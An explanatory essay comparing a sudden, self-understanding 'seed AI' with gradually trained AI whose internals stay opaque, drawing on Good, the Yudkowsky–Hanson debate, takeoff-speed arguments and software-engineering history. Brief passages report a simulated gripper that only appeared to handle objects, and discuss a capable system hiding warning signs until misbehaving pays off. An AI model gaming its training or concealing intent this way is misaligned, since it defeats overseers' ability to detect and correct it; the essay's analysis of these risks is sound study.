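# Would Advanced AI Arrive Suddenly and Understand Itself, or Be Built Step by Step with Opaque Internals?

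## What are the two expectations about how advanced AI would be built?

Advanced AI is an AI system that matches or exceeds skilled people across most intellectual work. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence (AGI). For decades, people have held two competing expectations about how it would be built.

One expectation is that a small group will work out in advance how a mind could operate and write a program to that plan. The program would understand what each part of its own code is for and rewrite the parts to make itself more capable. AI would have little effect on the world until the program ran, and within days or months it would surpass every human expert. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and the best-known advocate of this view, coined the term "seed AI" for the initial program in 1998.

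The other expectation is that companies would build AI in many rounds, testing and correcting each version before starting the next. The systems would become a little more useful each year, until one could do most of what skilled people do. Nobody would ever have a complete design, and neither the resulting system nor its makers could explain in detail how it works.

Each expectation combines answers to two questions: how suddenly advanced AI would arrive, and whether anyone would understand its internals. The answer to one does not determine the answer to the other. People could build an AI without understanding it because of how AI differs from ordinary software.

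### Written code and trained networks

An ordinary program is a list of instructions that one person writes and another can read. For example, quoted text in the programming language Python can open with a single or a double quotation mark, but it must close with the same kind. To make an editor add the closing mark automatically, a programmer writes a few lines that find the opening mark, store its kind, and put the same kind at the end. If the editor adds the wrong mark, someone opens the file, finds the faulty line and changes it. Similarly, a video-game character speaks a line of dialogue because a human specifically programmed it in, as Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, points out in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025).

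A neural network, the kind of system behind today's AI, has no such lines specifying its behaviour. It consists of layers of simple units, often called neurons. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the results and passes on a new number. A large network has billions of weights. Before training they are random, so the output is nonsense.

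Training changes the weights. For a language model (a network that produces text), developers take a passage of text and have the network predict each next word. The forecast scenario *AI 2027* uses the example "Pleased to meet", which usually continues with "you". The network assigns a probability to every possible next word. Suppose it gives "you" a probability of 0.2. A common measure of the error is the negative logarithm of that probability, here about 1.61, and it would be zero if the network had been certain of the right word. Calculus then gives, for every weight, how much a tiny change in that weight would raise or lower the error, and the training program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

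$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \frac{\partial E}{\partial w}$$

Here $E$ is the error, $w$ is one weight and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. After the step, the network might give "you" a probability of 0.21, which lowers the error to about 1.56. The program repeats this over roughly an internet's worth of text. Early in training, the network has something like reflexes for stock phrases. By the end, according to *AI 2027*, it has "sophisticated internal circuitry" that holds a lot of knowledge. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems, again by adjusting its weights.

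Developers choose the layout of the network, the data and the training rule. The training process then calculates the weights, without anyone choosing their individual values.

A trained network can close quotation marks correctly too, but it has no line of code that shows how. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes how a team at OpenAI looked for the mechanism. They trained small language models with most of the weights forced to zero, which left each neuron with only a few dozen connections. In one of these models, they could trace the whole procedure. Two neurons near the input detect that a quotation mark has appeared and which kind it is, and a later operation copies that kind to the end of the text. A programmer would have written much the same method. When the team removed everything else from the model, it still closed the text correctly, and when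 they deleted these few connections, it failed. Tracing a procedure is far harder in an ordinary network, because each neuron connects to thousands of others and most neurons seem to do several jobs at once. Even in the simplified models, large parts of the computation remained unexplained.

When the people who built a system cannot read off or explain its inner workings in this way, the system has opaque internals.

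### Four combinations

Crossing the two questions gives four kinds of future:

| | Internals understood | Internals opaque |
|---|---|---|
| **Sudden arrival** | A seed AI that knows and rewrites its own code | A new learning algorithm that becomes powerful almost at once |
| **Gradual arrival** | Trained systems whose workings people, or the systems, learn to read | Trained systems that improve year by year and stay hard to explain |

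The older expectation, in its full form, is the seed AI. *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), an essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, summarizes the typical story, in which a small team with very little computing power builds an AI that goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability in days, weeks or perhaps months. It does so through recursive self-improvement, in which each improved AI makes the next improvement. In this story, the AI's understanding of itself helps explain its speed, because a program that understands what its parts do can redesign them without waiting for human researchers.

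Present-day AI fits the second expectation, that advanced AI would be built step by step and have opaque internals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that AI is "grown more than designed", mostly by repeating one simple optimization step on an enormous amount of computing power. He compares studying the result to neuroscience, because researchers discover some small mechanisms but cannot describe the behaviour of the whole in a way they fully understand. He adds that large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them. The two parts of this expectation also support each other, because developers who cannot derive a good system from theory have to experiment.

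Byrnes expects advanced AI to arrive suddenly and still have opaque internals, a combination that people tend to overlook. He thinks language models will never become advanced AI, and that somebody will eventually find a different learning algorithm, closer to the one that the human cortex runs. Once that algorithm does anything impressive, he guesses that zero to thirty person-years of further work would take it past human ability in nearly everything, and that a single consumer graphics card might be enough to train it. The system would not need to rewrite itself for this to happen, and its internals would be hard to read. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2022), Byrnes explains that such a system would build up its own concepts from experience. A programmer who wanted it to aim at curing Alzheimer's disease would have to find that concept, unlabeled, somewhere inside a large learned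 data structure. People are a fair precedent, since they think well enough with a cortex whose workings, as Byrnes notes, nobody has yet figured out.

AI that arrives gradually and has internals people understand is still mostly a hope. Amodei wants an "MRI for AI", a scan that would reveal a model's faults and tendencies before its makers release it, and in 2025 he bet strongly that researchers would have one within five to ten years. Anthropic had by then picked out more than 30 million "features", patterns of activity that correspond to recognizable concepts, in the mid-sized model Claude 3 Sonnet, and had used another AI system to work out what the features meant. If AI systems became good at this and applied the method to their own weights, a system built step by step could end up understanding itself. Researchers are still far from this, since Amodei thought that even a small model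 might contain a billion concepts or more.

"Understood" can also mean understood by the developers or by the system itself. A company might understand a model's workings very well even if the model could not describe them accurately. The seed AI story needs a more demanding kind of self-understanding, in which the system knows how its workings produce its behaviour well enough to redesign them.

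### Sudden emergence and explosive aftermath

The word "sudden" also covers two different ideas. In *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, named two hypotheses that earlier writers had often treated as one.

Sudden emergence is a discontinuity in the progress leading up to AGI. Issawiki's *Sudden emergence*, an entry in an online reference on the subject, defines it as a run of mostly inconsequential systems followed by a jump to an extremely capable one. Explosive aftermath is a discontinuity that comes after AGI. Issawiki's *Explosive aftermath* defines it as the hypothesis that AI will improve extremely rapidly to superintelligence (ability far above any human's) once the first highly capable system exists.

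Garfinkel described the contrast more concretely in an interview that Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) published as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. He calls the sudden version "brain in a box", a phrase he takes from Yudkowsky. In this version, only narrow tools such as image recognizers exist for years, with modest effects on the world, and then a single system about as able as a person in most respects appears over a day or a month. He contrasts this with "smooth expansion", in which AI systems take over more tasks each year and individual systems become somewhat broader and more independent. By the time one system can do everything a person can do, it may already far surpass people at most of those things, in a world full of other very capable systems. It might then be hard to say which day advanced AI arrived.

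Either hypothesis could hold without the other. A brain in a box might appear overnight but improve itself only slowly, which would be sudden emergence without an explosion. Or AI might improve steadily for decades and then accelerate sharply once AI systems do most of the research. The second possibility is a common view. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and a leading proponent of gradual arrival, as saying that people in his field roughly agree that progress would be very fast by the time human-level AI exists. He says they mainly disagree about what happens before then.

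"Takeoff" is the field's word for the passage from today's AI to AI far beyond human ability. The terms "hard takeoff" and "fast takeoff" cause a lot of confusion because someone who predicts one could mean a jump to advanced AI, very rapid progress after advanced AI arrives, or both. Christiano expects the rapid progress but rejects the jump, so he could answer yes or no to "do you expect a fast takeoff?" depending on what the questioner meant.

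Gradual progress can also be fast. Christiano expects very powerful AI to come before incredibly powerful AI, probably by years rather than months or decades. But under the definition in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, even a rather short gap would count as continuous, as long as AI improves without sudden jumps. The essay also argues that if weaker systems already speed up AI research a little, and better ones speed it up more, the acceleration begins well before human level. Counterintuitively, the gradual path would then reach advanced AI earlier, all else being equal, than a path on which nothing speeds up until a sudden jump.

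### Warning and correction

These questions matter in practice largely because the answers affect how much notice people would get and whether they could fix their mistakes. In the interview with Lempel and colleagues, Garfinkel compares sudden emergence to the proof of a mathematical theorem, which someone might find tomorrow or in fifty years. He compares gradual progress to increases in computer speed, since nobody expects to wake up and find computers 10,000 times faster. People who see a change coming can do research and set up institutions beforehand, although climate change shows that they may not do enough.

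If advanced AI arrives gradually, small failures should also come before large ones. Garfinkel mentions a simulated robot gripper that, during training, moved between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be handling the object. Researchers learned from this harmless failure that training can produce deceptive behaviour. Developers could test remedies on weak systems, revise those remedies as the systems improve, and use the intermediate systems to help check the next ones.

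The two paths would also differ in who controls the outcome. According to AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a large jump would make it more likely that one party gains a decisive strategic advantage and that a great deal depends on a single deployment. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) that a gradual path leaves time to test and to bring governments on board, but that the result depends on competition among many companies and states, with nobody really in charge.

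OpenAI changed how it releases its systems after its view on this question changed. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company explains that it used to see AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It therefore treated its early systems with more caution than their abilities called for, and at first withheld GPT-2, a language model that looks weak today. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and concludes that the way to make the next system safe is to release the current one and learn from it.

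*A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025), a signed piece from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the research group most closely associated with Yudkowsky, objects that continuous progress may still be unmanageable. OpenAI also expects the world to end up more different from today's than today's is from that of the 1500s, with the transformation starting within a few years. Foreseeing that much change does not make it safe. The objection seems right as far as it goes, because time between one system and the next helps people correct mistakes, and continuous progress can be fast enough to leave very little of it.

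Opacity also limits correction. A programmer can fix a fault in ordinary code by changing the line responsible, but developers who find a fault in a neural network usually have to train the network further and test it again, and the tests cover only the situations somebody thought to try. Lempel put a harder version of the problem to Garfinkel, suggesting that a capable enough system might recognize that it should give no warning signs, and behave well until it could gain from misbehaving. Garfinkel replied that weaker systems would probably deceive people clumsily first, and that with many of them in use somebody would notice. His answer depends on AI arriving gradually and on deception showing in outward behaviour. If developers could read a system's internals, they would have a second way to detect deception.

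## Why did early theorists expect a system that understands and rewrites itself?

Most early writers on advanced AI assumed its makers would understand its internals. They could not see how anyone would build a thinking machine without first working out how thinking works. If people could work that out, the machine could presumably learn it too, and apply that knowledge to itself.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

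The best-known early argument comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good wrote that people could have a good enough machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. He expected machines to take over all the problems of science. The result might be a utopia or the extermination of humanity, so he thought it important to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

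In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

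Good's argument requires only that the machine be a very good engineer, not that it know how its own mind works. Human engineers design computers without knowing how their brains do it, and the machine could in principle do the same.

Good thought that the people who built the first ultraintelligent machine would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both. Much of his paper is about a "subassembly theory" of the brain, which he adapted from the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that neurons that are active together link up into groups. Good thought these groups helped explain how a brain physically stores and recalls meaning, and that an ultraintelligent machine would need to do both.

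### The seed AI loop

Yudkowsky wanted the machine itself to have this understanding. In *Re: AI*, a mailing-list message from 1999, he wrote that a seed AI would keep redesigning itself until it reached the limits of its hardware or became clever enough to invent nanotechnology and build whatever it needed.

Yudkowsky developed the idea in *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001) and *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002). His clearest example of the loop is in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), which collects his 2008 blog exchange with the economist Robin Hanson.

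Suppose an AI uses an algorithm, X, to store and retrieve its memories. To improve X, it has to know what X is for, which other parts of its thinking depend on X, and what would count as better. It might measure how quickly X brings up a concept and how useful that concept is. It then writes a better algorithm, X+1, and changes its own code to use it. Now it remembers better, and if memory matters for programming, it also programs better. The improved memory then helps with its next project, such as changing how it makes plans.

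Human scientists can study how the brain works, but they can't rewrite their own. A neuroscientist who worked out a better way for the brain to store memories would have no way to make her own brain use it.

The loop can also stall if an improvement doesn't reveal enough further improvements to keep it going. Yudkowsky compared the process to a row of dominoes, in which the size of any one domino matters less than whether it knocks over the next.

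How far the AI could take the loop would depend on how well it understood itself, and Yudkowsky described four stages of understanding. At the first, the AI only tidies code without changing what the code does, much as a compiler does when it translates a program into faster machine instructions. At the second, it has simple ideas about what code is for, so it can recognize that two differently written routines do the same job. He thought the AI of 2002 could not yet do this, at least not on its own. At the third, it can connect a measure of usefulness to a specific algorithm, as in the memory example, and so invent and test new algorithms. At the fourth, it understands how all its parts together produce intelligence, and can invent a new kind of mental process and fit it in with the rest.

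### Why the design had to be readable

Yudkowsky wanted a readable design mainly because the parts of a mind depend on each other. Evolution is poorly suited to designing such interdependent parts because it makes one small change at a time and keeps only changes that help immediately. In his words, "Evolution never refactors its code", meaning that it never reorganizes the internals of a working design.

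Yudkowsky's example was the genetic code, in which 64 three-letter "words" of DNA specify only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Several words are therefore redundant, and an organism could make new kinds of protein by using one for a new amino acid. But reassigning a word would alter every gene that contains it, which would kill any complex organism unless millions of other changes happened at once. A designer who knows everything that depends on the word can make all those changes together. Human programmers routinely do this with software, and Yudkowsky expected an AI that could read its own design to do it with its mind.

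He also thought people were poor programmers who had succeeded despite having no part of the brain that does for code what the visual cortex does for seeing. He compared a programmer to a blind painter who has to paint a picture one dot at a time. He thought that if the builders gave an AI a sense for code, it might program better than people before it matched them in general intelligence. This prediction has not held up well, because the language models that now write software learned mostly from text and code that people had written, and they work with the same programming languages and tools.

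Another reason was safety, since an AI that rewrites itself could accidentally change its goals. The Alignment Forum's *Seed AI* entry requires a seed AI to stay stable under modification and preserve its original goals. It points to the Gödel machine, a mathematical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky wrote that the only way he could see to build an AI that reliably kept good goals was for its programmers to have strong insight into intelligence and for the AI to modify itself with "deterministic precision".

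The early plans followed from these beliefs. In *Milestones for GISAI*, Yudkowsky (2001) listed the first milestones for a seed AI. The parts would have to work separately, and then all work together to produce one "choreographed" thought. He meant that the team would have worked out exactly how the thought would go and set up all the machinery beforehand, so nothing about it would be spontaneous or emergent. This is close to a pure case of all-at-once design, in which people complete the design before they build or test anything.

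Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to depend at first on its human programmers' understanding. He explicitly rejected the version people sometimes remember, in which a tiny program bootstraps itself from nothing. In *Levels of Organization* he called self-improvement "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI", and expected human programmers to do nearly all the work for a long time while the AI adjusted small components. In a 2002 mailing-list message, *Re: AI: This is how we do it*, he guessed that general intelligence would take 80% of the effort, self-improvement 10%, and making the AI friendly the remaining 10%.

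He did see evolution as one large exception. It had produced human intelligence without understanding anything, so a process without insight could evidently succeed if it ran long enough. He admitted that an AI might therefore improve itself from a core that did no deliberate thinking. He found this disturbing because he could not think of a way to give such a system human morals.

### The levels that evolution and people cannot reach

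By 2008, Yudkowsky had a more general account of why a self-rewriting AI would differ from everything before it. In the debate, he divided the work behind any solved problem into five levels:

| Level | In human history | In a seed AI |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive: what builds the mind | Natural selection | The programmers, and later the AI itself |
| Cognitive: the algorithms that do the thinking | Brain circuitry, which people cannot observe by introspection | Code that the AI can read and change |
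| Metaknowledge: knowledge of how to find things out | Science and mathematics | Science and mathematics |
| Knowledge | How gravity works | How gravity works, and how its own code works |
| Object level: the problem at hand | Building a bridge | Building a bridge, or a better memory algorithm |

In human history, improvements at the bottom of the table never led to improvements at the top. Evolution built brains over hundreds of millions of years, but the brains did not make evolution more effective. People used those brains to develop science, and science made more science possible. Farming fed more people, some of whom could become full-time inventors. But nobody used any of this to rewrite the brain's circuits, which have stayed roughly constant for the last ten thousand years. In Yudkowsky's earlier terms, these processes are "weakly self-improving" because the thing doing the improving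 stays the same while the pool of genes or knowledge grows.

An AI that rewrites its own memory algorithm connects the object level, the problems it works on, to the metacognitive level, the processes it uses to think. Yudkowsky compared the effect of this connection to reinvesting the interest from a bond that pays $10 a year instead of spending it. If the owner spends the interest, the total received grows by $10 a year, but if the owner buys more bonds with it, the total grows exponentially because those bonds pay interest too. He did not think anyone could use equations for this kind of growth to predict an AI's progress, but he thought they showed why past trends would be a poor guide.

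He concluded that a self-rewriting AI would probably either stop improving almost at once or "FOOM", his word for a leap far past everyone else in weeks or hours. He considered steady progress at a pace people could follow unlikely, because it would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

Yudkowsky had examples of self-improving programs that stopped improving. A compiler that optimizes its own code gets one boost in speed, perhaps 50%, and then can't improve itself further. EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, could modify its own rules of thumb, including its rules for finding new rules. Some of its changes helped, and a few of those led to further changes, but then the improvements stopped. Yudkowsky thought both programs were too weak to keep the process going. He had no example of a program that took off, so he based his prediction that a stronger one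 would do so on the argument from feedback and on what had happened with human brains.

### A few deep insights or thousands of small ones?

Hanson agreed that tools can improve other tools and so speed up growth, but he doubted that one small team or one machine could do this alone and leave everyone else behind. In his opening post, he asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that plans to keep improving its own tools in secret until it can take over the world economy. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

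His best example was a real project that resembled UberTool. In 1962, the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools, and he led a skilled team that did this for years. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and shared editing, well before most people had heard of any of them. If a few deep insights were enough, Engelbart's team should have gotten far ahead of everyone else. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thought that even a look at modern software would not have helped Engelbart much, because useful tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

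Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was missing its most important part, because the new tools helped the engineers handle text and share work but did not give them better brains. *Why AI may not foom*, an essay written a few years after the debate, illustrates the limits of such tools with a programmer who spends 5% of the day looking through code. A perfect tool for that task makes the programmer only about 5% faster.

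The essay accepts Yudkowsky's point about Engelbart but applies the same arithmetic to the seed AI. If intelligence consists of many components that each do part of the work, improving one barely improves the whole. An AI would have to improve almost all of them enormously, and a few that are hard to improve could hold it back. This seems to me the strongest part of the exchange for Hanson's side, because it applies even to an AI that can read all its own code.

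Yudkowsky's best example was the difference between people and chimpanzees. The two share about 95% of their DNA, and their brains have similar large-scale anatomy. The human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times. Those changes are modest, yet only humans build cities. Yudkowsky took this as a hint that a few final changes to a design might turn a fairly capable mind into a vastly more capable one. He also noted that evolution took about five million years to enlarge the brain fivefold, while a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

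He called this only a light suggestion, since five million years is enough time for many small changes to add up. *Why AI may not foom* replies that hunter-gatherers have the same brains as modern engineers but cannot build computers, so much of the gap between engineers and chimpanzees must come from what people teach each other. This reply fits Hanson's view well. On that reading, the comparison supports the importance of accumulated culture at least as much as the importance of a clever brain design.

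In a 2010 post included in the book, Hanson compared minds to cities. The land around New York was worth about $5.5 trillion in 2002, mostly because of how people had organized themselves on it, yet nobody has a deep theory of why the city works. He asked readers to imagine that some geniuses discovered such a theory, designed a perfect city and used the profits to rule the world. People don't worry about this, he wrote, because they think a good city comes from getting many details right. He thought the same was true of minds, and that nobody would ever know enough to redesign one from scratch.

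The two also argued about Cyc, a project in which Lenat's team entered common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, one statement at a time. Hanson liked it because it tried to accumulate the many pieces he thought a mind needs. Yudkowsky proposed testing the system by replacing every English word in it with a random string and seeing what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well, but Cyc would be left with almost nothing, because only its human readers knew what the words referred to. Hanson answered that a person whose every word became a random string could not hold a conversation either, and that answering encyclopedia questions might still be a good place to start. Yudkowsky had the stronger point about Cyc itself, but that point is weaker evidence on whether minds need many pieces, since the pieces might be necessary but impossible to type in.

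These examples reflected a disagreement about method. Hanson wanted to test new concepts on familiar cases before using them to predict something as strange as an AI explosion. Yudkowsky asked which concepts, tested before humans existed, would have let anyone predict humans. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to make a decent prediction.

Yudkowsky expected intelligence to be complex. In *Levels of Organization* he had blamed many of AI's failures on "physics envy", the search for one elegant principle, and described the mind as a large system of specialized parts that depend on each other. Hanson also expected many parts, but the two disagreed about whether one team could understand how the parts fit together well enough to design them.

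Neither of them gave much weight to the possibility that people could build such a system without understanding the result, as they since have. The procedure that trains a neural network is short enough for a small team to write. The many details Hanson had in mind end up in the network's weights, and they come largely from text that millions of people wrote. So one could say that both men were partly right, since a fairly simple method worked, and it worked by absorbing a huge amount of accumulated human knowledge.

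Yudkowsky did list something similar among the paths he considered possible in 2008. Programmers with only partial insight might build a mind that does many tasks well but cannot handle modifying itself. They would then improve it fairly smoothly, perhaps to average human ability. He thought this less likely than an intelligence explosion and said it would count against his view to some degree if it happened. He also said his analysis did not allow for such an AI to keep improving smoothly past very clever people without ever gaining insight into its own workings.

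### How the seed AI's supporters revised their view

In 2022, Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), addressed the charge that his side had spent years on the wrong picture. In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, Soares and Bensinger wrote that the main lesson had always been that a sufficiently smart AI would quickly improve to a level far above people, not "expect seed AI". In their account, Yudkowsky and his colleagues had stressed self-improvement because many people then believed that AI could not go much beyond human ability, or that growth would continue as usual if it did.

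They acknowledged that a seed AI had been one of Yudkowsky's top guesses. In 2003, neither neural networks nor anything else worked well, so it was reasonable to suppose that researchers were stuck because they did not understand intelligence. If they came to understand it, they could build something small and clean and let it improve itself. Soares thought Yudkowsky was then somewhat surprised by how little understanding people gained, and by how much intelligence brute-force methods produced anyway. Soares accepted that MIRI had been slow to see how far neural networks would go. In January 2015 he gave them only a 10–40% chance of leading all the way to AGI.

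Soares wrote that the big change in his view was that people might "fumble their way" to an AGI that can do extraordinary things before it does much self-improvement. If its mind were complicated and messy enough, it might master nanotechnology before its own workings. This reverses the original story, in which the AI had to understand itself before it became powerful.

One reviewer of the post objected that it rewrote history, because the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was called until 2013, had intended to build a seed AI and had said so on its website. Early documents support the reviewer and show that a seed AI was the institute's plan as well as its illustration. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) treated a seed AI as the method for creating smarter-than-human intelligence. Two years later, he wrote that he meant to try building a mind as soon as his organization found the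 money.

Soares is still right that the broader conclusion can survive without it. Good's 1965 argument depended on a machine that was good at designing machines, and he didn't mention readable code. Researchers now often use "recursive self-improvement" in this broader sense. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies the term to everything from AI research that people still do almost entirely themselves to research done mostly by AI systems.

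But Soares and Bensinger don't address how this revision affects the argument for speed. The seed AI was supposed to improve quickly largely because it understood its own design. An AI that cannot understand its own weights has to build better successors more like a human laboratory does, by training new versions and testing them. It may do this much faster than people, but the old argument that the process would take only days or weeks no longer applies directly.

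Yudkowsky had once planned an AI whose first thought would not surprise its programmers. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares describe modern AI as "grown, not crafted", because its engineers understand the training procedure but not the resulting behaviour. They give this lack of understanding as a main reason to stop building more powerful systems.

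## Does software engineering show that a complex system cannot be designed whole in advance?

Yudkowsky's early plan for a seed AI required its programmers to work out a mind's parts, and even its first thought, before the program ran. Builders of large software had tried to plan whole systems in advance since the 1950s, and many of the most experienced came to think that people cannot get a large, unfamiliar program right without building and testing versions along the way. If that also holds for AI, nobody was ever going to design an advanced AI whole. The main objection is that an unfinished AI could itself cause a disaster.

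### The waterfall model

Programmers call all-at-once design the "waterfall" model, because work flows down through a series of stages and never back up. Its best-known source is Winston Royce's paper *Managing the Development of Large Software Systems* (1970). Royce, who had spent years developing software for spacecraft missions, drew a chart in which a team writes down what the system must do, analyses the problem, designs the program, writes the code, tests it and hands it over to its users.

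Royce wrote that this plan "is risky and invites failure", mainly because testing came last. Only then would the team find out how long each operation took, how much memory the program needed and whether data moved in and out fast enough. Nobody could calculate these things in advance the way an engineer calculates stresses or orbits. If the program was too slow, a small patch would not fix it. The team would have to redesign much of it or change the requirements, and Royce expected the cost or the schedule to overrun by up to 100%.

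Mistakes in the difficult science were much easier to fix. Whole departments worked on orbital mechanics, but their results usually became a few lines of arithmetic, so correcting an error meant changing only those lines. The mistakes that were hard to fix concerned how the parts of the program worked together. A seed AI would have been especially prone to such mistakes, since Yudkowsky expected the parts of a mind to depend heavily on each other.

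Royce still thought the staged approach was "fundamentally sound", and he proposed repairs to it. One was to build any new kind of program twice. In a 30-month project, the team might spend 10 months on a small pilot version to test the riskiest parts of the design. Without a pilot, the manager had to rely on human judgment, which Royce called "invariably and seriously optimistic" about program design.

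Many readers remembered Royce's waterfall chart but not the repairs he proposed. Larman and Basili (2003), in *Iterative and Incremental Development*, a history of building software in rounds, quote Royce's son Walker as saying that his father always favoured iteration. According to Walker, Royce presented the waterfall as the simplest description of the work, and thought it would fail on all but the most straightforward projects. The US Department of Defense nevertheless wrote the waterfall into its standard for military software.

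### From throwing one away to growing software

In 1975 Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, similarly advised managers to plan to throw the first version away, because they would end up doing so anyway. Anderson (2000) repeats the comparison behind this advice in the lecture notes *Foundations of Software Engineering*. After chemical engineers work out how to desalt water in a laboratory, they build a pilot plant that produces 10,000 gallons a day before building one that produces 2,000,000. Software teams usually skipped the pilot step and delivered the first thing they built.

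Brooks did not think that repeated correction always improved a program. According to Brooks, in *The Mythical Man-Month*, each fix has a 20–50% chance of introducing another defect, because a fault that shows up in one place often has hidden connections to the rest of the system. If $p$ is the chance that a fix adds one new defect, and that defect needs its own fix, then clearing a single defect takes on average

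$$1 + p + p^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-p}$$

fixes. That is 1.25 fixes when $p$ is 20% and two when it is 50%, which a team can live with. But Brooks also described a study of successive releases of a large operating system, in which repairs gradually destroyed the program's structure and each release disturbed more of its parts. As $p$ approaches 1, the number of fixes grows without limit. Brooks expected this to happen to every large program eventually, at which point somebody would have to redesign it from the ground up. Iteration therefore works best when the builders understand the structure well enough to keep it in order.

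In *The Mythical Man-Month after 20 Years* (1995), Brooks withdrew his advice to throw one version away. He called it "too simplistic" because a team that followed it would still build a whole system before learning much from it. He now thought the waterfall model's assumption that the design was good and all the mistakes would be in the code was wrong. He also rejected its assumption that a team should build all the pieces before putting them together.

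Brooks recommended starting with a skeleton that runs but does nothing. For a program that has to respond to events, this might be a loop that calls each planned function in turn, with every function still empty. The team checks that the loop runs, adds a crude way to get data in and out, and then fills in the functions one at a time. Because the team has a working program at every stage, users can try it early and report problems while changes are still easy to make. Some teams at Microsoft did this daily, rebuilding the whole program each night, running the tests, and stopping other work if anything had broken.

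Brooks called this "growing" software. AI developers now use the same word about neural networks, but in a different sense, because Brooks's programmers wrote every added piece and could read it afterwards.

Teams were building large systems in rounds long before Brooks recommended it. Larman and Basili describe the command system for the first US Trident submarine, which had more than a million lines of code and a $100,000 penalty for each day it was late. IBM's team built it in four rounds of about six months. The main flight software for the space shuttle took 17 rounds over 31 months, because NASA kept changing what it needed. The shuttle team sounded almost apologetic about departing from the "ideal" waterfall method. Larman and Basili chose these projects to show that iteration has a long history, so we can't tell from their list how often iterative or waterfall projects fail. That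 would take statistics on failed projects. Several of the teams also wrote long specifications before they started, so they combined planning with iteration.

### Gall's law

John Gall makes the boldest version of the claim in *Systemantics*, a humorous book from the mid-1970s about why systems fail. He says that every complex system that works evolved from a simple system that worked. According to Gall, a complex system designed from scratch "never works and cannot be patched up to ..." (quoted in Matuschak, *Gall's law*), and you have to start again from a simple one.

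Gall offered this partly as a joke, though people often cite it as a law. In the passage read out on the podcast Traction Heroes (2025), he announces it with mock solemnity as a "limited and partial breakthrough" on a question that has resisted modern methods of investigation. He did not count systems of each kind, and examples alone are weak support for the word "never".

NASA's most careful software shows that a sufficiently patient organization can settle a great deal in advance. *Lessons From The Science of Nothing At All* describes a programme in which people agreed on a complete specification, down to the steps of each routine, before any programmer wrote the code. Each of the last three releases contained only one error. The labour required was equivalent to one person spending a twenty-year career on 1,600 lines. But the team was working on releases of an existing system, for a job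 that NASA already understood well, so Gall could fairly say that this system had evolved too.

Gall's law is also less of a problem for the seed AI than it first appears, because the AI's self-improvement would be a kind of evolution from a simpler system. But the seed has to work before it can improve itself, and Yudkowsky's seed was already complicated.

AI has not removed the need to iterate on ordinary software. In *Spec Driven Development isn’t Waterfall* (2026), Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, describes how programmers there and elsewhere now write a specification and let AI agents produce the code. Brooker says that people still discover most requirements by showing users a working program, not by planning everything first. After each round, they revise the specification and the agents rewrite the code to match, which makes the cycle faster.

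### A system that nobody could test

These writers all assumed that a team could test its program and survive the failures. In 1985 David Parnas, a leading software engineering researcher, considered a system where that assumption did not hold. The system was President Reagan's proposed Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which would use sensors and weapons to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. Parnas joined a panel on its computing, resigned in June, and explained why in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985).

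Parnas began by contrasting software with older kinds of engineering. In most physical systems, a small change in the input produces a small change in the output, so an engineer can test a few cases and infer what happens between them. Software does not behave this way. A program can be in an enormous number of distinct states, and one that works in a million of them may fail in the next. Parnas thought mathematical proof would not solve this problem soon, since the proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines. A proof could also show only that the program met its specification, which might itself be wrong.

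People can rely on software anyway because, as Parnas wrote, "programming is a trial and error craft". Programmers do not expect to get a program right the first time, and they spend at least as long testing and correcting it as writing it. Much of the correction happens in the field. The US Navy flew programmers out to its ships by helicopter, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls.

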